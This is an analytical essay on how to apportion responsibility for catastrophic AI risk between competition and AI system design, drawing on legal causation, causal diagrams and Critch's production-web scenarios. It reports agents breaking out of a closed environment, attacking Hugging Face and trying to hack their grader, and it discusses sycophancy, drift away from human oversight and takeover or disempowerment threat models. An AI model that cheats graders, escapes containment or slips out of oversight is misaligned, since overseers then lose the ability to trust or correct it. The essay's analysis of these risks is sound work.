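# Economic incentives and AI design as causes of catastrophic risk, and how to apportion causal responsibility between them

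## What is in dispute and what counts as a cause

Artificial intelligence (AI) companies train computer systems that write software, do research and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Many researchers, and the heads of several of these companies, think such systems could lead to a catastrophe, but they disagree about why. Some blame competition among companies and countries, which leads developers to skimp on safety. Others blame the systems themselves, which their makers only partly understand, and many blame both.

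The disagreement reached a wide audience in September 2026, when the heads of rivals Anthropic, OpenAI, Google's AI business and xAI called for slower development within days of one another. The Axios article *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) described their position as a dilemma in which a company risks falling behind if it slows down and losing control if it presses ahead. These risks correspond to the two suspected causes, since the first exists only because of economic competition and the second only because of how the AI systems are designed.

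### Catastrophe, incentives and design

The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with one of the most capable models will "materially contribute" to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars in damage. AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature* summarizes the definition with "result in" instead of "contribute". The difference matters because a model can contribute to a disaster that also needed a careless operator and an unguarded network.

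Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, used "existential" for outcomes far above that threshold, from which humanity could not recover. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguished three: extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilization, and a permanent loss of human influence over the future, which could happen even if people remained healthy and materially comfortable. They warned that evidence of severe disruption is not yet evidence of extinction, because extinction would also require every attempt at intervention and recovery to fail. A cause's share of the risk may also depend on the outcome. Competition might account for most of the risk of a billion-dollar accident but much less of the risk of extinction, or the reverse.

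Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gives an example between the extremes. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he feared that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents (systems that act by themselves over many steps) could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

Competitive incentives are the commercial or military rewards and pressures that make a developer better off moving faster or spending less on safety when rivals exist. A company without rivals might still hurry out of greed or impatience, but that would be a different cause with different remedies. For example, in September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations above a trillion dollars. Martin explained in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* (2026) that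 neither wanted to slow down without some assurance that the other would not exploit the delay, and that the stock market also discouraged both from slowing down. Martin likened this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by pressing on, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both held back.

AI design is the way developers build and train a system, including what the training rewards and how far its builders can understand and direct it. Developers reward the outputs they want, but they poorly understand the inner workings of the system that results. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, lists this difficulty among the technical obstacles to managing risk. For example, if an automated grader scores an agent's work during training, the agent can raise its score by doing the task well or by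 tampering with the grader, and the training rewards both unless somebody notices. In the summer of 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of a closed environment to cheat on their tasks, attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and, by Amodei's account, also tried to hack the grader. Alignment is the degree to which an AI system pursues what the people it acts for want, and researchers would call those agents poorly aligned.

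Hendrycks and colleagues classed an AI race as an "environmental/structural" cause and the difficulty of controlling very intelligent systems as an "internal" one. They also listed malicious use and organizational accidents, so competition and design may not account for all of the risk. The two causes are also not fully separate. Engineers often choose a training method under a deadline, and they may face that deadline because of a rival. In that case, competition does some of its harm through design.

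### The rival claims

In its simplest version, the view that competition is to blame is that developers could make the technology safe if they weren't competing. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the political commentator Karpf (2026) called the present race for market share and investors' cash "a recipe for the worst possible outcomes". Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote, "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race" (quoted in Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). Amodei comes close to the same view, estimating that even an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

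The opposite view is that even a careful developer would fail with this technology. Martin argued that if models are more capable than the people who design and train them, those people have by definition lost the ability to impose their will. Greater capability does not rule out control by definition, since clients direct lawyers who know far more law than they do, but the worry does not depend on that claim. The AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, granted that safeguards solve most of the problems of today's systems, but still judged Anthropic's best practice "woefully inadequate" for what is coming.

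A third group says that a catastrophe needs both causes. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wrote that losing control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can look inside it, and whether they are willing, or required, to hold it back when something looks wrong. The first two are matters of design, while willingness to hold a model back depends largely on incentives. On this account, an opaque model is dangerous mainly when its developer is under too much pressure to delay its release.

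How much a careful developer could achieve is an empirical question, and evidence on it has only recently begun to appear. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) described the difficulty of alignment as open and hotly disputed, partly because nobody could have decisive evidence before sufficiently capable systems existed. By September 2026, Amodei thought current models were capable enough for their developers to learn a great deal from them about what goes wrong.

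### A spark and dry wood

A fire can illustrate the ideas about causation that the dispute depends on. A worker in a shed is cutting metal with a grinder when a spark lands on a stack of dry timber, and the shed burns down. The timber would not have caught fire if it had been damp, and without a spark it would have lain there for years, even though it was dry.

The most common test of causation in English and American law is the but-for test, which counts something as a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* explains that the test appeals to people because they care whether an act made a difference to what happened. In a shed fire, the spark passes the test, but so do the dryness of the timber, the oxygen in the air and the decision to build the shed of wood, and the test gives no way to rank them.

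Some of the excess disappears once a speaker names a contrast, the alternative with which a cause is compared. It mattered that the timber was dry rather than damp, but not that it was dry pine rather than dry oak. The outcome can have a contrast too, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* gives the full form as "c rather than c* causes e rather than e*". Schaffer (2011), in *Contrastive Causation in the Law*, argued that courts already reason this way, because they compare a defendant's breach of duty with lawful conduct. If safety rules required a guard on the grinder, a court would compare grinding without a guard to grinding with one. The breach did not cause the fire if this spark would have slipped past the guard anyway, even though the grinding did.

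When people name a cause without saying what they are comparing events with, they tend to compare them with what they consider normal. They blame a fire in a timber yard on the spark, because the wood there is always dry, but blame a fire in a foundry, where sparks are constant, on whoever left timber lying about. Part of the dispute over AI may arise in the same way. Someone who takes the technology as given will blame the race between developers, while someone who takes rivalry as given will blame the design. The claim that competition caused a catastrophe is incomplete until the speaker specifies the alternative, such as two developers instead of five, only one, or five under a common rule.

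The spark and the timber also show interaction, in which the effect of one cause depends on whether another is present. A spark ignites dry timber but not damp timber, so any statement of its effect has to specify the state of the timber. By contrast, if two hoses fill a tank, one delivering 60 litres and the other 40, their shares are clear because each would have delivered the same amount with the other turned off.

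No such reading is available for the fire. Suppose the shed was worth $10,000. Removing either the spark or the dryness would have saved the full $10,000, so the savings from the two add up to $20,000, twice the actual loss. Adding the causes one at a time doesn't settle the shares either, because whichever cause is added second accounts for the whole loss. No physical evidence from the fire favours an even split over 70 to 30, though an even split looks reasonable. Dividing the loss therefore requires choosing a rule, and the formulas that statisticians and economists have devised for this purpose use different rules.

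Overdetermination raises a different problem. It occurs when several causes were each enough for the outcome, so that removing any one changes nothing. Suppose lightning strikes the timber at the moment the spark lands. The shed would still have burned without the spark, and it would still have burned without the lightning, so the but-for test counts neither as a cause and leaves the fire without one. Courts reject this result. According to *Causation in the Law*, Anglo-American courts hold two culpable people liable when each did enough to produce the harm, and they almost always hold a culpable person liable even when the rival cause was a natural event such as an avalanche.

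Using these ideas, we can restate the claims about AI as claims about four situations. The table presents every outcome as certain, which nobody believes, to show where the views differ.

| Situation | Competition decides | Design decides | Both needed | Either is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race, with systems that are hard to direct | Catastrophe | Catastrophe | Catastrophe | Catastrophe |
| Race, with systems that are easy to direct | Catastrophe | Safe | Safe | Catastrophe |
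| No race, with systems that are hard to direct | Safe | Catastrophe | Safe | Catastrophe |
| No race, with systems that are easy to direct | Safe | Safe | Safe | Safe |

The top row is closest to the present situation, and the forecast there is the same under all four views, so a catastrophe would not settle which view was right. Evidence has to come from the middle rows, which nobody has observed at full scale. People who think both causes are necessary agree with those who blame competition about what would happen without a race. They disagree about whether a race would be harmless if the systems were easy to direct.

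### Cause, blame and remedy

The owner of the burnt shed may want to know what caused the fire, who should pay for it, and how to prevent another. These questions can have different answers. Lightning can cause a fire without anyone being to blame. A worker who ignored the rule about guards did wrong even if the guard would have made no difference. The best protection may be a sprinkler, though few people would name the lack of one as the cause.

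Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2022), the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates transport accidents in the United States to determine "one or more probable causes", not to establish anyone's liability or blame. The NTSB's *Certification of Party Representative*, which guides companies that assist its investigations, describes safety recommendations as the most important product of an investigation and says they may address deficiencies with no direct bearing on the probable cause.

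The same distinctions apply to AI. When a training method causes a disaster, the blame falls on people and companies. A company that cut corners to beat a rival would deserve blame for doing so even if a careful company would also have failed to control the technology. Even if competition were proven to have caused a catastrophe, ending competition might not be the best protection against the next one, since better-defended computer networks might do more at less cost. People can also agree on the cause and disagree about the remedy. Karpf accepts Amodei's statement that a commercial race makes the risks more acute, but objects to letting the AI industry police itself.

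Legislators want to apportion responsibility before a catastrophe happens, and they can use an estimate of how much risk a given rule would remove. If competition is the main cause, a rule has to bind all the serious rivals, because limiting one company would give another the lead. If design is the main cause, the industry would build something dangerous even without a race, so the law has to govern what developers build. The law outlined in Amodei's second essay covers both possibilities by combining testing and risk assessments with limits on the speed of development.

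Courts assign liability after the harm has happened, and they have to assign it to particular parties. Nobody can sue competition or a training method, so a court has to consider both through the conduct of particular companies. When dividing liability among several wrongdoers, Anglo-American courts can weigh how strongly each one's conduct is causally connected to the harm, as well as how much each was at fault. Amodei wants responsibility for AI harms "apportioned based on fault", in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes and endorses. This would divide responsibility by blame, and a company's share of the blame could be very different from its share of the causation.

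Accident investigators have an easier task, since they can name several probable causes without putting a percentage on any of them. People deciding what to research or fund have to choose between work on alignment and work on getting rivals to accept common limits. They need to know how much another year of effort on each would change. If competition accounted for most of the risk but nobody could reduce that competition, they would do better to spend the year on design.

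## Stating the question so that it has an answer

Suppose a legislator asks an analyst how much of the risk from AI comes from competition and how much from design. The analyst can't answer, because the legislator hasn't said which disaster to consider or what to compare each cause with. To make the question answerable, the analyst has to name the outcome and the possible causes, choose two levels of each cause to compare, and draw a diagram of which causes affect which others. A different choice at any of these steps can change the answer severalfold.

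### Naming the outcome

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes four meanings of "risk": an unwanted event, the cause of such an event, the probability of the event, and the expected loss, which is that probability multiplied by the size of the loss. Only the last two are numbers that an analyst can divide between economic incentives and AI design, and the shares can differ depending on which number is divided.

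Suppose there is a 2% chance of an AI accident that costs $10 billion, so the expected cost is $200 million. Slowing the race would halve the chance, which would reduce the expected cost to $100 million. Better containment would leave the chance at 2% but limit the damage to $2 billion, which would reduce the expected cost to $40 million. An analyst who measures expected cost will conclude that containment matters more than slowing the race. One who measures the probability of an accident costing over $1 billion will conclude that containment does nothing, and one who sets the threshold at $5 billion will conclude that it removes the whole risk.

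The outcome also needs a date. A five-year delay would remove much of the risk of a catastrophe before 2032, but it might remove little of the risk before 2100 unless developers used the extra years well.

Most discussion of existential risk concerns what Kasirzadeh calls decisive catastrophes, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent system. In an accumulative catastrophe, smaller harms such as cyberattacks, manipulation and false information weaken institutions until a modest shock causes a collapse. A takeover might depend on how one company trained one model, while an accumulative catastrophe could come from thousands of products, none very dangerous alone. Fixing the worst of them would do little. An analyst who counts only takeovers will miss any harm that competition causes by increasing the number of such products.

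### Choosing what to compare

In *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice*, Dong (2022) gives a medical example of a badly chosen cause. Total cholesterol includes LDL, which promotes heart disease, and HDL, which protects against it. Suppose a trial finds that patients with a medium total are 20% less likely to develop heart disease than those with a high total. The researchers still don't know the effect of total cholesterol, because the same total can contain different amounts of each kind. When a mixture is this misleading, Dong recommends replacing it with its components.

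Economic incentives are a mixture too. Companies hurry to beat rivals, but they also fix models that misbehave in order to keep customers. In *Separating AI’s Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems*, the security expert Schneier (2026) noted that the largest developers have made their models better at staying within their guardrails because they gave that problem priority. We can compare the present with a slower race, which would have less hurry, or with a world without the profit motive, which would also lack the commercial reward for reliability but would still have military rivalry.

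Without the profit motive, people might also build different systems. Schneier's example is Apertus, a model that Swiss public institutions trained on licensed data, using existing public computers and hydropower. If Apertus proved safer than a commercial model, the reason might be its makers' incentives, its size, or its training data.

The table shows how much the comparison matters. It starts from an invented 10% risk of catastrophe, with five companies racing and a training method whose failures often go unnoticed.

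| Alternative | Risk under the alternative | Proportion of the risk removed |
|---|---|---|
| The same five companies, slowed by a common rule | 7% | 30% |
| Two companies instead of five | 6% | 40% |
| Five developers without a profit motive, working for rival states | 9% | 10% |
| Five racing companies that use the best testing now available | 8% | 20% |
| Five racing companies with a training method whose failures are always caught | 1% | 90% |

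From these figures, one analyst could report that incentives account for 10% of the risk and design for 90%, while another could report 40% for incentives and 20% for design, even if they agreed on all the facts. Comparing current competition with a mild slowdown, but current design with a perfect one, decides the answer in advance in favor of design. There is no neutral scale for comparing the size of a change in competition with the size of a change in design, so analysts should at least choose changes that people could plausibly bring about and publish the comparison they used next to the percentage.

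Epidemiologists have had a similar dispute over obesity. Hernán and Taubman held that nobody can attribute a number of deaths to obesity without specifying how people would lose the weight, since exercise and liposuction may affect mortality differently. *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* objects that this rule would stop researchers from treating states such as high blood pressure as causes. Pearl (2018), in *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*, argued that obesity has an effect of its own, however a person came to be obese. Governments can restrict cigarette advertising but can't simply stop people smoking. Researchers still want to know what smoking itself does, because that knowledge holds across countries and helps them predict the results of many policies.

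Pearl's reply works less well for competition. The body responds to smoke in much the same way everywhere, but "competition" covers the number of rivals, the size of the leader's lead and the patience of investors, which may affect developers differently. A legislator therefore needs an estimate for a particular rule. A researcher who wants more general knowledge could study one measurable component, such as the number of companies within six months of the leader.

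### Drawing what affects what

A causal diagram has an arrow from each cause to whatever it directly affects. A simple one for AI might contain this chain:

rivals → deadlines → training method → unnoticed failures → catastrophe

The causal diagram would also need an arrow from deadlines to early release, and another from early release to catastrophe. These arrows form a path from competition to harm that doesn't go through the training method. The training method is a mediator, a cause through which an earlier cause has its effect. An analyst who attributes to competition all the harm that follows from it, and to design all the harm that follows from the training method, will count the harm that competition causes through the training method twice. Dividing responsibility among the causes in a chain takes a separate calculation.

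The items in the diagram must also be distinct. If the analyst measures competition by the amount of testing that companies skip, and design by how little testing the models have had, both measures record the same fact. They will then match perfectly, but the match is not evidence of cause and effect.

*Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) describes a case that shows why the whole causal chain matters. After a self-driving Uber car killed someone in 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside competitors' cars, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering closing the project. A diagram of the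 crash needs an arrow from this pressure to the decision to disable the brake, and another from the brake's oversensitivity to the same decision, because engineers would have had little reason to turn off a brake that gave no false alarms.

Technology can also affect competition. Zwetsloot and Dafoe suggested that AI could make a contest look more like a winner-take-all one. It could also help states find one another's hidden nuclear weapons, which would give each a reason to strike first in a crisis. A standard causal diagram can't contain loops, so the analyst has to give each item a date. For example, competition in 2026 affects the systems of 2027, which affect competition in 2028.

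### Flattery as a test case

Schneier wants to separate technological problems from the problems of capitalism. He counts a model's tendency to mix up facts as technological, and the question of who pays for its electricity as a matter of incentives. He also imagines an AI assistant that saves a doctor time. The doctor could spend that time listening to patients, or the practice's managers could give the doctor five times as many patients and dismiss four colleagues. Which happens depends on market incentives, since the assistant is the same in both cases.

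Sycophancy, the tendency of a model to tell users what they want to hear, is harder to classify. Schneier lists it among the technological problems, but his explanation, that developers "choose to train models that please users", is about incentives. The case matters in practice, because OpenAI had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o in 2025 for flattering people too much.

An analysis of sycophancy should consider both design and incentives. The training method, which rewards answers that users like, is part of the design. The company's reason for using that method comes earlier in the causal chain, and it may not be competition, since a monopolist also wants satisfied customers. To test the effect of competition, an analyst can ask whether the same company would train a less flattering model if it had no rivals. To test the effect of design, the analyst can assume the rivals remain and ask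 what would happen if the company could reward answers for being useful rather than pleasing. If either change on its own would stop the flattery, both causes were necessary, and attributing the problem to only one would obscure the other remedy.

Schneier concludes that society faces "independent choices" about technology and about politics and economics. The choices are independent in the sense that a government could change the rules of the market without changing training methods, or the reverse. That doesn't mean the two causes arise separately or that their effects simply add up. Schneier grants that capitalism shapes technology and that technology shapes markets.

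### Accidents, misuse and root causes

Many people divide AI risks into accidents, in which a system behaves in ways nobody intended, and misuse, in which somebody uses it to do harm. Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that both labels describe only the last step before the harm. They proposed adding a structural perspective, which means also examining how incentives and circumstances push even competent, well-meaning people toward dangerous choices. They suggested that after an avalanche, it may be more useful to ask why the slope was so steep than what set the snow moving.

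Structural risk overlaps with accidents and misuse, so it isn't a separate third category, nor is it the same as competition. The Uber crash, for example, was an accident with a structural cause. If six of ten imaginary disasters were accidents and four were misuse, seven of the same ten might also have structural causes, and the three counts would add up to seventeen. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a post written with the AI policy researcher Jess Whittlestone, therefore rejects the question of what proportion of the risk is structural. It recommends asking how much a change in incentives would reduce a particular risk, compared with other measures. The list by Hendrycks and colleagues has the same problem. It puts an AI race beside malicious use, but both can contribute to one disaster, since a terrorist might use a model that its developer released too early in order to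 beat a rival.

The labels also suggest who is to blame. In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, Krueger (2023) complained that "accident" excuses developers who should have known better. The AI researcher Rohin Shah replied that people do blame Boeing for the accidents of its 737 MAX airliner, and that "structural" sounds more like an excuse because it suggests that nobody in particular did wrong. Steven Byrnes noted that some disasters are neither accidents nor misuse. If two countries' AI systems fight a war and everyone dies in the crossfire, each system may have done what its generals asked, and neither country need have been a villain. An analyst can still use the labels as reminders to look for careless engineers, malicious users and bad incentives, but can't treat them as shares that add up to a total.

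A more promising approach is to look for root causes. One account lists three: developers rely on deep learning (the training of large neural networks) without knowing how to use it safely, they are under pressure to build the most powerful capabilities, and they explore possible designs without a clear stopping point. Reliance on deep learning is a matter of design, and an analyst can compare it with reliance on a better-understood method. The pressure to build powerful systems has to be separated into its sources, because the account attributes it to ambition and curiosity as well as competition. The lack of a stopping point may be partly a result of that pressure. It can still be a separate factor if the analyst compares it with a legal limit on capability, which would stop the exploration even if companies remained as eager as before.

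According to the same account, each root cause can create catastrophic risk alone, and together they make it more likely and more severe. Its example of deep learning's danger is a warning system that mistakenly reports a nuclear attack, leading people to order a retaliation. But a country has such a system only because it has a military rival, so the example doesn't show deep learning creating catastrophic risk alone.

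### Causes the question leaves out

The legislator asked about competition and design, but a third cause, such as developers' beliefs, could be responsible for some of what the analyst attributes to those two. According to AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), many influential people in AI companies favour total utilitarianism, the view that the right action is the one that produces the most total wellbeing. If AI systems could be happier than humans, and far more numerous, this view might favour letting them replace us. Andrew Critch, a researcher at UC Berkeley, estimated that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because AI would be morally superior, and about 5% because it would be fitter to survive.

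Those figures are one person's estimates, and the essay concedes that perhaps none of the employees it names would endorse extinction. But less extreme beliefs could still matter. Someone who expects superintelligence to cure most diseases has a reason to hurry even without a rival. Newport (2026), in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, argued that Anthropic and OpenAI could stop developing their riskiest agents and lose almost no expected revenue, and guessed that they continue because of faith in salvation through technology. The claim about revenue is doubtful. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, expected agents to be profitable for investors, at least in the short run, and thought the market was already rewarding developers for making systems more independent.

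If beliefs do matter, they can make it hard to tell whether competition causes risky designs. Suppose that faith in superintelligence leads people both to found rival companies and to choose risky designs. Risky designs will then be most common where competition is fiercest, even if competition does not cause them. Statisticians call this confounding. The usual remedy would be to compare companies that face different numbers of rivals but whose leaders have similar beliefs, but there are too few leading developers for the comparison to be precise.

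Another candidate is the power of the technology itself. Nielsen argued that the basic danger is the power superintelligence would give to whoever wielded it, human or machine. A system that has enough biological knowledge to cure diseases also has enough to design them, and people can remove its safeguards. Nielsen cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred dollars' worth of further training made an openly available model far more helpful for producing agents that could cause a pandemic. On this view, a catastrophe could still happen even if every system were perfectly obedient and there were no race, because a murderer might use one of those systems.

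Nielsen also thinks that progress on alignment can increase the danger. Developers trained ChatGPT on people's ratings of its answers, which made it much more polite and helped make it a very successful product, and its success helped start the present race. If that is right, the diagram needs an arrow from better alignment to fiercer competition. Nielsen says the best reply to his larger argument is that societies usually deal with new dangers as they appear, and would have superintelligent help. He doubts that institutions could keep up, but nobody has yet tested that forecast.

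The analyst should therefore treat capability as a separate factor. The legislator's question about competition might become how much lower the probability of an AI accident costing more than $10 billion before 2036 would be if there were two leading developers from now on instead of five. This estimate should let capability change, because faster progress is one way competition could do harm. The question about design would compare a training method whose failures testers catch before release with one whose failures they often miss. The analyst should first hold capability fixed, because otherwise a method could seem safer only because it produced a weaker model. That estimate would leave out the acceleration Nielsen fears, so the analyst would need a second one that lets capability change in response to the better method.

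## The argument that competition is the decisive cause

One way to test the claim that competition is decisive is to suppose that every AI system does what its owner wants, while companies and countries compete as hard as they do now. If a catastrophe would still follow, competition can cause one without bad design, and alignment research alone can't prevent it. If not, competition is dangerous only in combination with systems that are hard to direct.

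### Fears of capitalism

In a 2021 interview with the journalist Ezra Klein, the science fiction writer Ted Chiang said that "most fears about A.I. are best understood as fears about capitalism". He thought most people worry that companies will use a new technology to cut costs by laying people off, and that they would fear it much less if the whole world ran on Scandinavian principles, with universal health care, child care and perhaps a basic income.

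That harm easily passes the test, because the AI assistant in Schneier's medical practice did exactly what its owners wanted and four doctors could still lose their jobs. But unemployment is much less severe than extinction, and a generous welfare state would protect nobody from an engineered pandemic. In Chiang's comparison, Danish companies still have to keep up with their rivals, but the workers they dismiss keep their health care and some income. His argument is therefore mostly about who bears the losses from a new technology. He probably wasn't thinking of extinction, since he argued in a *New Yorker* essay at about the same time that computers will probably never achieve runaway self-improvement.

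Marxist writers give competition a larger role. An article from marxist.co.za (2025) blames the fear of AI on the "anarchy of the market", which leaves humanity without control over its own technology. *Why We Fear AI* explains this using the example of oil companies. A chief executive whose company earns less than the expected profit soon loses the job, and a company that accepts lower profits loses market share. Executives therefore tell themselves that if they don't do it, someone else will. If they are right, only a change in the market would make a difference, because any executive's replacement would do the same thing.

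In *Is AI going to kill us all?*, Wittekindt (2026) responds to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic that September and accused it and OpenAI of racing towards self-improving superintelligence. Wittekindt considers such self-improvement impossible with today's technology. He argues that AI models get their abilities from humanity's collective knowledge, which a handful of monopolies took without payment and now sell back. This complaint about ownership could be justified even if AI never endangered anyone's life. His case against self-improvement is weaker, because shortages of data and computing power might slow it without preventing it, and learning from people doesn't limit a system to human ability. For example, programs that first learned Go from human games beat the best human players after practising against themselves.

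None of these writers explains how competition could kill everyone even if AI systems followed their instructions, but Andrew Critch, a Berkeley researcher, has tried to.

### The production web

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch (2021) told several stories in which humanity dies out although no single person, company or machine is the cause. The first begins with software that studies a company's accounts and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that it can do almost all of their work. Companies that don't use it fall behind, so it spreads through nearly every industry.

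The most automated companies negotiate fastest, and they begin to trade mainly with one another. They build factories run by robots and replace their remaining workers, who receive generous retirement packages. They form what Critch calls a production web, which needs nothing from companies outside it. Regulators lose track of the web when its members stop using ordinary banks. Nobody can win a lawsuit against it, because antitrust law requires proof of harm to consumers, and consumers are getting cheap goods. Even board members can't tell whether their companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. By the time everyone is sure of the danger, the companies are too well defended and too necessary to shut down. They gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need but machines don't.

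Critch then changed the details. In one version, the software replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks automate themselves to keep up, and governments demand detailed reports from the companies. Countries with looser rules attract more of the companies and prosper, so the stricter countries relax their rules or lose influence. Each version ends the same way. Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, which tends towards the same result whoever carries out the steps. For example, if one member of a group walking to a restaurant stops to look in a window, the others carry on and the straggler catches up. It hardly matters who is in front. Persuading the whole group to eat elsewhere may be easier than persuading one member to leave the group.

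The argument is that removing one company from the story, or aligning its software, would change little because another company would take over its role, while reducing the pressure on all of them might change the ending. The competitors here are the companies that use AI, and they could race one another even if a single developer supplied them all. Limiting how fast the leading developers can advance would delay that race, but it wouldn't stop their customers from automating everything they could with the systems already on sale.

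Critch wrote that, besides competition, one could blame the combined behaviour of many companies and machines, each of which played a significant part. On that view, a natural remedy is to give all of them a strong preference for keeping people alive and in charge. He described this remedy and the reduction of competitive pressure as complementary and "arguably necessary".

### Losing influence by consent

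*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes a similar process that extends beyond the economy. As *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) explains the idea, competition has often been good for people, but AI could reverse that trend by making their participation unnecessary to economies, governments and cultures. People might then voluntarily hand over influence, one step at a time, to more competent systems. A government that depends on its citizens' work and taxes has a reason to listen to them, but it would have less reason if automated companies provided most of its revenue.

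The process might begin before AI systems work alone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) predicts that people working without AI will first face competition from teams of humans and AI assistants. If those teams are more productive, they will win business even if their work reflects human values less well. More and more of the important work in the economy and culture could then drift away from what people value.

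According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), this kind of account requires no single misaligned act, because people keep their formal authority but lose their real influence through ordinary competition. That seems to pass the test, but two doubts remain.

One question is whether the loss of human influence would be permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki count disempowerment as permanent only if people lose both their influence and every realistic means of restoring it. If the machines still obeyed their owners, the owners could order them to give control back. A company that did so alone might lose to its rivals, so the owners would need an agreement, and some might prefer to leave things as they were. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) also points out that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted progress in AI. A long interruption could give people time to repair their institutions.

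The process may also not need competition. Sienicki and Sienicki note that people may delegate decisions simply because a system appears more capable or reliable, and they could do that in a country with only one AI supplier. *The Veto Variable* argues that a single AI system with the goal of human welfare could produce the same outcome without a rival, because taking away people's power to overrule it would reduce welfare only slightly by its own measure. If the process can happen with or without competition, ending competition would remove only one of its causes.

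### Are the companies in the story aligned?

Several researchers objected to the production web in the comments under Critch's post. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of alignment, wrote that the story describes ordinary misalignment, because the management software does not pursue the goals of the people using it. Critch's text partly supports this reading, since it describes the companies' true objectives as large, opaque networks of parameters that developers had tuned to produce good business results.

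Kosoy allowed that competition could create two further problems. AI systems serving different people might together produce a result that all of those people dislike, as fishing fleets do when they empty a sea. Aligned systems might also have to compete with unaligned ones already in use, and then they could not give up much performance for safety. Recent experience supports the general worry about groups. Anderson concluded in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that the safety properties of individual agents often do not carry over when the agents act together.

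The alignment researcher Paul Christiano asked Critch why an automated chief executive that wants what the shareholders want wouldn't tell the board where the company is heading. He also asked why, when food and oxygen run short, it wouldn't work as hard to secure them as it works to supply its factories with electricity.

Critch answered by describing a series of small concessions. At first, the automated executive meets regularly with the board, which keeps its decisions close to what the board wants. But the meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the executive to act without them. The executive may warn that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely, and the board tells it to go ahead anyway. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but they can't reach an agreement. The heads of the leading AI companies described a similar problem when they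 called for slower development in September 2026.

Christiano disagreed, because he considered a system that keeps its owners satisfied with each decision while drifting away from what they really want to be a central example of misalignment. Critch preferred to treat alignment as a matter of degree, and used a calculation to show why small imperfections matter. If each decision had a 99.99% chance of being safe, a company that made a million of them would almost certainly make a fatal one, because 0.9999 to the power of a million is very close to zero. The calculation assumes that the errors are independent and that nobody can correct them in time. People correct most business mistakes, but they might correct fewer once the board meetings had stopped.

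Another commenter suggested that the disagreement depends on how hard the checks are. If a small team could review the executive's conduct in a couple of days, the system was only slightly misaligned and competition removed an easy safeguard. But the system was badly misaligned from the start if the review took a large fraction of the effort that went into training it.

The phrase "what its owner wants" is also ambiguous, since it can mean either what the owner asks for or what the owner would want if they understood the consequences. One reader of the exchange pointed out that a company can raise its share price by poisoning the place where its shareholders live. An AI system that did this because it was told to maximize the share price would be following its owners' instructions but harming their interests. Catastrophe is much easier to imagine among systems that are aligned only in the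 first sense. Christiano meant the second, and in that sense the story fails the test.

### What it costs to keep human values

Even a well-aligned company might have to abandon its owners' values if keeping them were expensive. Christiano thought the cost was too small to matter. He imagined an economy in which the average participant saves and reinvests 99% of income, while someone who cares about other things saves only 95%. He estimated that by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold, that person's share of it would have fallen by about half.

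The loss is actually smaller. If everyone earns the same return, wealth grows in proportion to the savings rate, so the wealth of a person who saves 95% grows about 96% as fast as the average. When the economy has grown 10,000-fold, that person's wealth has grown about 6,900-fold (10,000 to the power of 0.96), so their share has fallen by 31%. Their share would fall by half only after the economy had grown about 28 million-fold.

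The correction strengthens Christiano's argument, but the result depends heavily on how much income goes to human purposes. If safety and a decent life for people took half of that income, the savings rate would be 50%, and the same calculation would leave the person with about 1% of the original share. Christiano expected the cost to be low because an economy that had grown so much could feed and protect everyone with a tiny part of its output. Critch accepted that supporting people would cost little in the long run, but he worried about the early years, when a company or country that ignored human values might gain a lead over those that respected them.

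To explain how, Critch imagined two rival cultures that both want to preserve human values. In one of them, a group emerges that cares only about efficiency. The group makes its culture more productive, and by the time the culture's leaders see the danger, they are too weak to suppress the group. The rival culture feels threatened and lets a similar group grow. Each step is too small to alarm the authorities, but the efficient groups end up in charge and eventually lose control of their own survival.

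This version passes the test because Critch specified that the technology is aligned with the people in the efficient group. The people themselves don't care enough about humanity's survival. Competition helps them win, but it isn't the whole cause, since the group must also have dangerous aims.

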